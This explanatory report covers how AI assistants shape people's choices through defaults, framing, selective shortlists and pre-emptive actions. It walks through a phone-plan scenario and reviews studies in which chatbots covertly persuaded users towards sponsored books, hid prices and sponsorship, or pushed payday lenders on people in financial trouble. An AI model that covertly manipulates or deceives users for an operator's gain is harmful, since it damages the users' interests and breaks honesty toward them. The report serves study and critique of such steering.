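# Nudging, pre-empting and automating decisions: how AI can shape choices without people noticing

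## Choice architecture, nudges and what AI adds

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented to the person choosing among them. Every choice has an architecture, since a menu has to list some dish first and the boxes on a form have to start out either ticked or empty. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge is a feature of the choice architecture that predictably shifts behaviour without removing options or much changing their costs. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) gives the usual example, in which putting healthy food at eye level is a nudge but banning or taxing unhealthy food is not.

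Chatbots, search summaries and shopping assistants now arrange many of the options people choose from. When someone asks a chatbot which laptop to buy, it selects the options, orders them and describes them. This makes it part of the choice architecture, whether or not anyone meant it to push people in a particular direction.

One of the strongest nudges is the default, the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. In *The Power of Suggestion*, the classic study of defaults, Madrian and Shea (2000) followed the staff of a large American health care and insurance company that changed how people joined its 401(k), a workplace retirement plan that takes contributions out of pay. Before April 1998, employees who wanted to save had to fill in a form or phone the plan's record keeper, choose a contribution rate and pick investments. From then on, the company automatically enrolled every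 new hire, putting 3% of their pay into a money market fund. Anyone could opt out or change the rate or investments at any time, and the employer's matching contributions and the menu of funds did not change.

By mid-1999, 49% of the people who joined the company in the year before the change were in the plan, compared with 86% of those who joined in the year after it. This comparison understates the effect because the earlier group had had about a year longer to sign up. At equal lengths of service, the figures are 37% and 86%. The company dropped a one-year waiting period at the same time, but Madrian and Shea checked this separately and found that it made almost no difference. For comparison, they cite earlier research in which financial education at work was associated with participation 8 to 12 percentage points higher.

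The default also probably lowered some employees' savings rates. Three-quarters of the automatically enrolled savers stayed at the 3% rate, which only about one in ten of the other participants had chosen. Some of these savers would not have joined on their own, but Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of the new hires would have joined anyway and picked a different rate, most likely a higher one. They suggest that employees kept the default partly out of inertia and partly because many took it for investment advice from the company. The second explanation is directly relevant to AI assistants, because people often go to them for advice.

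"Steering" here is a neutral word for any influence that moves a person towards a particular option. It is covert when the person is unaware of the influence or its aim. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish rational persuasion, coercion and deception roughly as follows. Rational persuasion offers a person reasons to evaluate. Coercion constrains the options until only one is reasonable. Deception plants a false belief. The 3% default was none of these, because it came with no argument, left every option open and involved no lie.

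Manipulation is harder to define. Most people would agree that it is influence that is wrong because of how it works on someone's decision-making, but philosophers dispute the exact definition. Some say the wrong lies in bypassing reason, others in pressure or trickery. Researchers can still describe how a system steers people, and measure by how much, before deciding whether it manipulates them.

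### What changes when an AI system arranges the choice

The insurance company gave every new hire the same default, but an AI system can write a new presentation for each person. Recommender systems, which suggest products or films, have long given reasons for their suggestions, but mostly by filling in fixed templates. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) had a language model write a separate explanation for every pairing of user and product, and tested the results on 529 people choosing instant coffee or hotels. Stating sustainability information plainly left choices essentially unchanged. When the model framed the same information differently, or added what other people tend to choose, the share of sustainable choices rose to 69% and 67% respectively. The products on offer stayed the same, and producing each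 version took only an instruction to the model.

Unlike a pension form, an AI assistant can also respond when someone hesitates. If a person objects to a price, for example, the assistant can describe the price differently. The conversation also provides information about the person, because people tell an assistant what they need, what they can afford and what worries them.

A chatbot with memory keeps that information after the conversation ends. Before today's kind of chatbot existed, Susser and colleagues described digital interfaces as choice architectures that companies configure in real time from data about the user, and that keep learning as the person uses them. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this kind of personalised, continually updated nudge a "hypernudge". A record of past conversations gives a chatbot richer material for hypernudges than a history of clicks would.

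An AI assistant also follows instructions from its operator, the business that deploys it. The operator usually writes these before the conversation starts, and the user doesn't usually see them. Some are innocent, such as answering in Spanish or sticking to questions about banking, but an operator may also tell the assistant to put a partner's products first. The user may then be unable to tell who chose that order, whereas new hires at the insurance company could work out who had chosen the 3% rate.

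Finally, an AI system can take actions, such as buying or booking, as well as give answers. Such a system is called an AI agent. Frey and Ethayarajh list shortlisting job applicants, booking travel and banning content among the decisions that agents already make with little or no human oversight.

AI does not necessarily steer people more strongly than older methods do. A crude default, identical for everyone, raised participation by almost 50 percentage points among employees with equal lengths of service, and a personalised message would have to be remarkably good to match that. But personalisation certainly makes the influence harder to study from outside. Madrian and Shea could measure the effect of the default because everyone who joined in a given year faced the same one. If each person sees a different presentation, a researcher needs either the operator's records or many test conversations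 to find out whether there is any pattern.

### How many people choose this way

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, found that about half of American adults use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily. Six in ten say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another one in ten are not sure whether they have. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports from the same survey that 42% of all adults use chatbots to look for information, 20% for medical advice, 20% for diet and fitness information and 10% for emotional support or advice.

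Other polls give higher numbers. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. That poll was taken in May and Pew's in February, and respondents may take "large language model" to cover more than "chatbot", but neither difference obviously explains the whole gap. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 22% of users said they had felt manipulated. This figure is hard to interpret, because people cannot report steering they failed to notice, and some may report manipulation where there was none.

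Estimates for shopping are even further apart. EMARKETER's *AI is quietly deciding which products consumers never see* cites a February 2026 survey in which 63% of US consumers had used AI for product research. L.E.K. Consulting's *Thanks to AI, Consumers Are Arriving at Brand and Retailer Sites* (2026) puts the share at about 30%. L.E.K. asked only about purchases in the past three months, which probably explains some of the difference, and the lower figure seems the safer guide to current habits.

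The L.E.K. survey is more useful on what people ask AI to do. Comparing options and narrowing them down make up 53% of the main uses, well ahead of discovering products (19%). Among AI users, 46% said they began their research with a stand-alone AI tool and 24% with a search engine. When they recalled a similar purchase two years earlier, the figures were 25% and 43%. A search engine returns a list of results for the user to sort through, while an assistant typically returns a few options or a single recommendation. Almost all AI users (94%) say they check the assistant's output before they buy, for instance against reviews or a retailer's site. These checks can catch false claims, but they are less likely to reveal an option that the assistant left out, because a person who looks up reviews of three products will not necessarily come across a fourth.

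Sales data from the 2026 holiday season suggest the same. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from AI links grew 91% over the year before. Those visits were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase, up from 17% a year earlier. The assistants may be persuasive, or people who click through from them may already have been close to buying. Either way, shoppers seem to be making more of their decisions before they reach the retailer's site.

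Handing a whole purchase over to an AI agent is still uncommon. In L.E.K. Consulting's April survey, 8% of AI users had completed a purchase entirely through an agent. But the practice is growing fast. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports 197 times as many orders by AI agents over the Thanksgiving shopping period as in the 2025 peak season, on the company's own network of merchants. When growth starts from a small base, orders can multiply this much and still be a small share of the total.

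Habits also differ a good deal between kinds of decision. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% of adults were using chatbots for information about the US midterm elections in October 2026, shortly before the vote. The figures for shopping therefore can't be assumed to apply to voting.

### One phone plan, five points of influence

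Suppose a woman who uses about 6 GB of data a month asks an AI assistant to find her a phone plan. Of the forty plans on the market, the one that suits her best is from a small carrier and costs $18 a month for 10 GB, with no contract. The assistant's operator earns a commission from a larger carrier, whose plan costs $35 a month for unlimited data, with a two-year contract. The operator has told the assistant, in instructions she cannot see, to favour the larger carrier wherever its plan meets the customer's needs. That plan meets her needs, but it costs $408 more over the two years. The assistant can try to get her to sign up for it at five points, without saying anything false.

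The assistant can reframe the information she uses to decide. It describes the $35 plan as "unlimited data for about $1.15 a day" and the $18 plan as the one that slows down after 10 GB. Both descriptions are accurate, but the assistant leaves out that she has never come near using 10 GB.

The assistant can choose which plans she sees. Its shortlist might contain the $35 plan, a $60 plan with extras she has no use for, and a $38 plan with less data. The $35 plan looks like good value next to the other two. The small carrier is missing from the list, but the assistant has not claimed that the list is complete or includes the cheapest plan.

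The assistant can adapt its nudges to her. Months ago she mentioned running out of data on a trip, so it brings up travel. When she hesitates over the two-year contract, it tells her, truthfully, that she can cancel within the first fourteen days. Another customer with the same needs but a different history would get a different conversation, and neither would see the other's.

The assistant can act on a prediction before she has chosen, which this report calls pre-empting. Her current contract ends next month, and her past purchases suggest that she tends to accept the first reasonable offer. Before she asks for anything, the assistant fills in the application for the $35 plan, arranges to carry over her number and sends her a message with a single button to confirm. She can refuse, but she would then have to start the search herself, so it is easiest to accept what the assistant guessed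 she would want.

Or it can make the decision for her. She delegates by saying "just sort it out", and the AI agent signs the contract and emails her the terms, all of them correct. If she does nothing, the contract runs for two years. The carriers now have a reason to aim their nudges at the agent. Frey and Ethayarajh found signs of something similar on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. Listings written after ChatGPT's release carry more information that a language model can use in deciding whether to select a product, with little or no change in what human readers can use.

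An operator that earned no commission, or a more scrupulous one, could use the same five techniques to move her towards the $18 plan instead, and she might be just as unaware of them.

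## Reframing the information a person decides on

Framing means choosing one of several accurate ways to present the same information. In the phone example, "unlimited data for about $1.15 a day" is a true description of the larger carrier's $35 plan, and it makes the plan sound cheap. Frey and Ethayarajh cite a well-known medical case in which patients are far more likely to consent to a treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although either rate can be calculated from the other.

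An assistant instructed to favour one plan can reframe the choice in many ways. It can emphasise the feature on which that plan wins and mention its two-year contract only in passing. It can describe the plan first, so that the customer judges the others against it, and give it a full paragraph while the others get a line each. It can také a warm tone for that plan and a flat one for the rest. Selective caveats are probably the hardest to spot. "Coverage may vary in rural areas" is true of nearly every carrier, but if the assistant says it only about a small carrier, the customer will take it for a difference between the carriers.

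Checking each sentence for accuracy would not catch this, because the problem is the sentences' combined effect. It can also arise without a sponsor. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of guidelines for public officials from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, gives the example of asking a chatbot for the best way to reduce traffic congestion in a city. The chatbot might recommend charging drivers, because that cuts peak traffic by 15–25% and raises money, or it might recommend more public transport, because that serves all income levels and lowers emissions. Both answers are defensible, but the first frames congestion as a problem of efficiency and the second as a problem of fairness. An official who sees only one may not realise that there was a choice of values to make.

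### The arithmetic of a biased recommendation

Knowing that an assistant is biased only partly protects people from its influence. Bayesian persuasion, a model published by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow in 2011, shows why. In the model, a sender chooses a policy for what to tell the receiver in each possible situation, and commits to it before learning which situation holds. The receiver knows the policy, hears the message, revises their belief by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) and then does whatever looks best to them. The sender cannot remove options or change what they cost.

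To change the phone example slightly, suppose the sponsored plan is the best fit for 30 out of every 100 customers like this woman. She doesn't know whether she is one of the 30, so she starts out believing there is a 30% chance that the plan fits her. She will take it if she comes to believe the chance is at least 50%. The assistant can tell from her usage whether it fits.

Without any advice she turns the plan down, because 0.3 is below 0.5. If the assistant recommends the plan only when it fits, 30 customers in 100 take it. But the operator can do better than that. Let the assistant recommend the plan every time it fits, and also 3 times in 7 when it does not. Then 60 customers in 100 hear a recommendation: the 30 whom the plan suits, and 30 of the 70 whom it doesn't. A customer who knows this policy and hears a recommendation works out her new belief as follows:

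0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough, because people in the model settle ties in the sender's favour, so all 60 take the plan. The other 40 get no recommendation and correctly conclude that the plan is wrong for them.

No policy can do better than 60% against customers who reason this way. Their beliefs, averaged over all the messages they might hear, must equal the 0.3 they started with. If more than 60% of customers ended up with a belief of 0.5 or higher, the average would be above 0.3.

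The customers as a group gain nothing from this advice. A threshold of 0.5 implies that a customer gains as much from buying the plan when it fits as she loses from buying it when it doesn't, so the 30 good purchases and the 30 bad ones cancel out. An honest assistant would have produced 30 good purchases and no bad ones. Knowing the policy does protect her from being worse off, on average, than she would be with no assistant.

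A customer who wrongly trusts the assistant completely doesn't have even that protection. She believes it recommends the plan only to people it suits, so any recommendation makes her certain that it suits her. The assistant can recommend the plan to all 100 customers like her, and all 100 will take it, including the 70 it doesn't suit. This works even if she trusts it less. As long as she thinks the assistant recommends the plan to at most 3 in 7 of the people it doesn't suit, she will accept every recommendation, however often it actually makes one. Customers can't see the operator's instructions, so they have to guess the assistant's policy, and someone who signs a phone contract every two years gets few chances to correct a bad guess.

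In this model, a message matters only as evidence, and its wording has no separate effect. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds that effect by letting a frame, such as an advertising slogan, shift the receiver's starting belief before any recommendation arrives. The shift need not follow Bayes' rule. Suppose a line like "the plan for people who hate surprises" raises the phone customer's starting belief from 0.3 to 0.4, although the plan still suits only 30 customers in 100. The assistant can now recommend the plan to two-thirds of the people it doesn't suit, and a recommendation will still bring her belief to 0.5. About 77 customers in 100 then take the plan, up from 60 without the slogan.

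Framing is less dependable when the sender can't also adjust the recommendation policy. Dütting and colleagues prove that with a fixed policy, a tiny error in predicting how people will read a slogan can have a large effect, because a customer whose belief stops at 0.49, just short of the threshold for buying, buys nothing. They also prove that finding even a nearly optimal frame with a fixed policy is computationally hard in general. When the sender can adjust both, small errors do little damage. They used language models to predict how consumers would react to slogans and to write better ones, with promising early results. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models carry out this kind of persuasion in dialogue, in settings such as recommendation letters and courtrooms, and reproduced the results of the classic theory. Simulated receivers are a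 weak guide to how people behave, though, and few real shoppers use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs.

### Selling sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on real shoppers. The participants were 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read eBooks. Each browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive after the experiment. The researchers had randomly designated as "sponsored" a fifth of the books each person saw.

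One group used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. The other four groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b). With one of these groups, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. With the other three, it was told to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of those three groups was warned about this and saw "Sponsored" labels throughout. With another, the chatbot was also told to hide what it was doing.

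Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, or zero if the person noticed no bias.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
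| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Moving from search to chat made no significant difference, so the conversational format seems to matter little by itself. Instructing the model to persuade had a large effect, and there were no significant differences between the five models.

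The warning and labels lowered the share choosing sponsored books by 5.7 points, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The researchers ran the label and concealment groups in February, about three weeks after the others, so the comparison is slightly less reliable than one within a single experiment. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that a "Sponsored" label will be enough. Some chatbots presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

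Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, but it still sold sponsored books to many more people than search did, and few of them noticed. In the group that faced open, unlabelled persuasion, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did were right 80% of the time about which books the chatbot had pushed. The difficulty was becoming suspicious at all. The label group's 35.1% score is odd, given that the labels were in plain view. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the way the chatbot argued. Some may also have thought that openly labelled promotion didn't count as bias, in which case the score understates how many noticed the promotion.

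The researchers then offered participants a choice between keeping their book and taking $1 in cash. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, which seems too strong. About two-thirds of participants took the dollar even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. This suggests that most of them did not care much which book they had chosen, which presumably made them easier to steer.

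The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points in the chat group without persuasion, but barely changed in the search group. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so they had apparently not learned everything they wanted to know from the labels.

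In the group with open persuasion and no labels, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books, and linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often. Their descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. They gave the other books caveats or warnings 55 points more often, and flat descriptions that gave no reason for interest 42 points more often. Falsehoods were rare (3 points), but the chatbots often made plausible claims about a sponsored book's reputation that nothing in the catalogue supported (43 points), so the 61.2% can't be attributed to strictly truthful framing alone.

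Underselling the alternatives predicted a sponsored choice better than praising the sponsored book did. Hedging about the other books had the strongest link (about 21 points), followed by describing them flatly (19 points) and tailoring the pitch to the reader (12 points). Praise had no significant link. These results are only correlational. The models picked their tactics during each conversation, so readers who were easy to sway may also have prompted more of these tactics. Praise also appeared in nearly every conversation, leaving very few without it for comparison, so the analysis could have missed a substantial effect.

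If the result holds, though, it helps explain why so few people noticed. Someone on guard against a sales pitch will scrutinize the enthusiastic paragraph about one book but probably not the dull sentence about another. When the chatbots were told to conceal the persuasion, they almost stopped describing the other books flatly and halved the personal tailoring, but kept most of the hedging. These changes account for a little over half of the gap between open and concealed persuasion.

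The experiment covered a single session and one cheap kind of product, and the researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. In the chat groups, the sponsored book was picked at random from five close matches to the request, so on average it was as suitable as the other four, and participants lost little by choosing it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a chatbot could talk 61% of people into a clearly worse deal, such as a phone plan that costs $408 more. But it may understate the effect in some ways, because a real advertiser would promote books to the people most likely to want them, and trust might build up over many conversations.

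### Framing that nobody intended

The chatbots that persuaded people to choose sponsored books had been instructed to do so. Models also frame information without being asked, sometimes in response to small details of the user's question.

In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested whether chatbots favour whatever already exists. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one of their cases, in which a political staffer asks whether to pause wind turbines during bird migration, reducing their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause, but when the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

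The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and presented each version both as a new plan and as an existing one. Across 28,800 responses in total, six chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. Differences between the chatbots explained very little of the variation.

Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because repealing them has drawbacks and someone presumably had a reason for adopting them. But the prompts differed only in which option was already in place, and a doubling is a large effect for that one difference. Two officials weighing the same trade-off in different cities could get opposite advice without realising why. The researchers found no strong sign of the bias in advice on recipes or home heating, and they measured only what the chatbots recommended,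 not whether anyone acted on it. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes suggests that users counter the bias by asking the chatbot to make the case for doing something new.

The wording of a question can also change a chatbot's moral advice. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that language models favour inaction more strongly than people do, and that their advice can depend on whether "yes" or "no" is the answer in favour of acting. People don't show this sensitivity to "yes" and "no". Someone who asks "should I stay?" may therefore get different advice from someone who asks "should I leave?", although the decision is the same.

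*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) adapted six classic choice problems, including a budget allocation and a choice between college job offers, for conversations with a chatbot. Framing and the status quo still influenced people's choices. A chatbot that leans towards existing arrangements may therefore reinforce a tendency the user already has.

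### Summaries

Summarising always involves framing, because a summary has to leave things out. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had language models summarise product reviews and news interviews, then compared the sentiment of each summary (positive, negative or neutral) with that of the original. The sentiment changed in 26% of cases. In 10% of cases, the summary leaned noticeably towards the earlier part of the text, which could make a review that begins with praise and ends with complaints seem more favourable than it is.

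UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers deliberately picked summaries with extreme changes of framing, so this gap of 32 percentage points shows how much a badly skewed summary can influence people, not how much a typical one does. The participants also weren't spending real money.

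A typical summary may even be less positive than the original review. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), breaks the changes down by direction. For product reviews, the most common shift was from positive to neutral, so the models toned praise down more often than they added it.

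A change in sentiment is not always a distortion. In one example, a reviewer spends several sentences praising a Samsung tablet, then says they are returning it. The classifier rated the review as neutral and GPT-3.5's summary as negative, which counts as a change of framing. But the summary includes the return and the reasons for it, and arguably conveys the reviewer's verdict more clearly than the review does. The 26% figure is best read as a measure of how often summaries change the tone, and it comes from models that are small or old by current standards.

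The researchers found no fix that worked in every case. Instructing a model to be "an unbiased summarizer" made little difference in most cases. Another method summarised the beginning, middle and end of a text separately and gave each about a third of the summary. With one Llama model and a set of product reviews, this made the summaries more complete overall but raised the share that leaned towards the beginning of the text from 7% to 15%.

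Summaries can shift opinions as well as purchases. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that chatbot summaries of historical events influenced readers' social and political opinions, even though the summaries answered simple questions and were not meant to persuade. When the researchers gave the summaries a deliberate conservative slant, readers' opinions became more conservative overall, but mainly among people who already leaned that way, according to PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*. Framing therefore has some limits, at least on subjects where people already have firm views.

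AI advice can also counteract framing. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) gave 3,793 adults in the UK and US four scenarios designed to trigger well-known biases. One of these biases was the decoy effect, in which an unattractive extra option makes another look better, as the $60 phone plan did for the $35 one. Some participants had no AI help, some could click for advice, some saw it automatically, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect on their decision. The advice could reduce the biases, but its effect depended on the bias and the assistant's design. An assistant designed to reduce such biases might have reminded the phone customer that she uses only about 6 GB a month.

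## Choosing which alternatives a person sees

An assistant can steer a person by choosing which options to mention, even if it describes each one fairly. The shortlist is the set of options the person sees and compares. In the phone example, it includes three of the forty plans on the market but not the $18 plan that suits the customer best.

### How forty plans become three

Getting from forty plans to three usually takes four steps, and the best plan can drop out at any of them.

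The assistant first retrieves candidates from a database, a web search or what its model learned in training. It may miss the small carrier's plan because the operator's database covers only partner companies, the carrier's website blocks AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages for AI systems), or the carrier rarely appeared in the training text. A model can also omit a brand it has information about. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) proposes follow-up questions to distinguish these cases.

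Filtering then removes the candidates that break some rule. If the customer asks for a "reliable" network, the assistant might interpret this, without telling her, as carriers that own their masts, which rules out most small carriers.

The assistant ranks the remaining plans by a score that might combine price, fit and reviews, and might also include the operator's commission. Finally, it cuts the list to the few plans it will mention, or to one. If it mentions only three, the person doesn't see the fourth-ranked plan, just as they don't see plans the assistant never retrieved.

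Each step receives only the plans that the previous step passed on, so even a perfectly fair ranking can't include a plan that retrieval missed. Small errors also add up. If each of the four steps independently keeps the best plan 90% of the time, that plan reaches the customer only about 66% of the time.

Search engines go through similar steps, but they leave most of the results within reach. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, points out that visibility in a search engine is a matter of degree, whereas a chatbot's answer either names a brand or doesn't. Many people never scroll far, though, and the order of results can influence them. In 2015 the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that biased rankings in a mock search engine could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, though, putting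 sponsored books first had very little effect. Someone who distrusts a search ranking can scroll down, but a chatbot user has to think of asking for more options, and has to ask the same system that left them out.

### A good choice from a bad list

Suppose five plans are worth 10, 9, 6, 5 and 4 to the customer, and the assistant shows her only the last three. She compares them carefully and picks the plan worth 6. She ends up 4 points worse off than if she had seen the full list, even though nobody pressured her, her reasoning was sound, and everything she believed about the three plans was true.

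To steer her to a particular plan, the operator has to fill the rest of the list with worse ones. If the list has three plans, the worst one the operator can get her to choose is worth 6. If the assistant recommends only one plan, the operator can get her to take any of the five, provided she accepts the recommendation. The table shows what she gets if she always picks the best plan on the list.

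| Plans shown | List chosen against her | List chosen at random (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 9 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

With a random list of three plans, she loses only 0.7 points on average, because nine times in ten the list includes at least one of the two best plans. With a list of three chosen against her, she loses 4. So most of the harm in this example comes from how the operator picks the three plans rather than from showing only three. With a single recommendation, even a random pick leads to a large loss.

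A suspicious customer could work out that something is missing only if she knows roughly what the market offers. If she knows that plans worth 9 or more are common, a list whose best plan is worth 6 will look odd. But people who know the market that well have less need of an assistant.

### Two flights and a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Washington tested how language models choose when the operator's interests conflict with the user's. They describe seven kinds of conflict, including recommending a more expensive sponsored product, interrupting a purchase to promote a sponsor, hiding a sponsored product's flaws and promoting a service that would probably harm the user. They tested 23 models from seven families on these conflicts, mostly in the role of a flight-booking assistant. The operator's instructions encouraged the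 model to favour certain airlines but did not require it to.

In the main experiment, each model had two flights to choose from, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Wu and colleagues recorded which flight each model recommended, so these figures don't show how often the cheaper flight went unmentioned.

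The models also treated customers differently according to their apparent wealth, which the researchers signalled through details such as occupation. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. When a model was allowed to reason before answering, the rate rose by 17.5 percentage points for well-off customers and fell by 9 points for poorer ones, though the fall could be due to chance. A rich customer gains nothing by paying double for a similar flight, even if it makes some sense for a model to worry less about price when the customer is rich.

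In a second experiment, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight anyway. When they did, they concealed prices in 21% of cases on average and failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65%, but the researchers found no false statements about either flight.

The worst results came from a scenario in which a customer in financial trouble asked for advice and the operator's instructions named payday lenders as sponsors. Of the ten models the researchers plotted, only Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the lenders. The others did so at least 60% of the time, although the operator had instructed them to promote the lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit.

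Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten models with freely available weights and two from OpenAI. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and all ten recommended it more often to wealthier customers. With GPT-3.5, raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 percentage points, while raising the operator's commission from 1% to 20% hardly changed it.

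The exact percentages are uncertain. When Maier and colleagues had three different AI models classify the same 1,000 replies, the share counted as recommending the sponsored flight was 47%, 65% or 71%. Both studies used invented customers, so they measure what models recommend, not what people buy. Even the newest models Wu and colleagues tested now have successors, which may behave better or worse. Still, a replication on mostly different models found the same general pattern.

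### Narrowing that nobody paid for

Shortlists can also leave out good options when there is no sponsor. Żatuchin, who is affiliated with the company Rankfor.AI as well as a university, put 250 buying questions to three AI systems, five times each, in February 2026 and again in September. The questions covered five industries, with ten brands tracked in each. For 204 of the questions in February, at least one tracked brand appeared in 80% or more of the answers. The brands' shares of recommendations barely changed in seven months. A person who asked again, or asked later, would therefore have seen much the same names.

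Within each industry, though, the systems spread their mentions fairly evenly over the ten brands. The average Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all brands get equal mentions and approaches 1 when one brand gets nearly all of them, was 0.30. The most frequently named brand was the same across the three systems for only about 60% of questions. Most of the ten brands were among the biggest sellers in their industry, so these results are weak evidence about the chances of a small firm like the $18 carrier.

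Other evidence suggests that familiar brands have an advantage. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, describes research in which conversational AI moved shoppers' attention from best sellers to established "top brands", which often cost more. People using the AI trusted it less than others trusted ordinary search, and found the task harder, yet they spent more. Models may also favour their own makers' products. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) found that models rank these products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark performance would justify. The effect is small, but when a model recommends only one or two products, it could occasionally determine which ones appear.

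For *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) sent five models almost a million requests for restaurant recommendations in 304 neighbourhoods of five US cities. When the models had to choose from fixed lists of real restaurants, 41.5% of the restaurants were never recommended. That figure presumably counts each model separately, because nearly a fifth were not recommended by any of the five. Retrieval can't explain these omissions, since every restaurant was on the list given to the model. A restaurant that no model recommends has no way of finding out why. In the researchers' simulation, widespread reliance on such advice moved customers away from chains and towards independent restaurants.

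Voting advice gives a clearer test, because the full list of parties is public and researchers can work out which party matches a given set of views. Before the October 2025 Dutch election, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with two established online voting aids. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, first in over 56% of cases. One chatbot did so in more than 80%. Several other parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), almost never came first, even when the views entered matched theirs exactly.

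Studies of other elections found similar gaps. Simon, in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, describes a test by the civil liberties group Liberties during Hungary's 2026 campaign. ChatGPT and Gemini often directed people away from the party whose views they shared, Tisza, which went on to win a two-thirds majority, and towards other parties. The list of parties also changed between identical requests, so a party could be missing from a voter's list by chance.

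For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (2026), Miyazaki and Hall gave five models 36,300 invented profiles of Japanese voters. A voter's opposition to changing the constitution made a model 37 to 98 percentage points more likely to recommend the Communist Party, although at least two other parties held equally left-wing positions on the issue. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to retrieval, because the Communist Party's website and newspaper are open to AI systems while major news outlets block AI crawlers. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. The two Grok models showed the largest effects although they drew mainly on national newspapers, and GPT-5 Mini, which relied most on party websites, showed a smaller effect.

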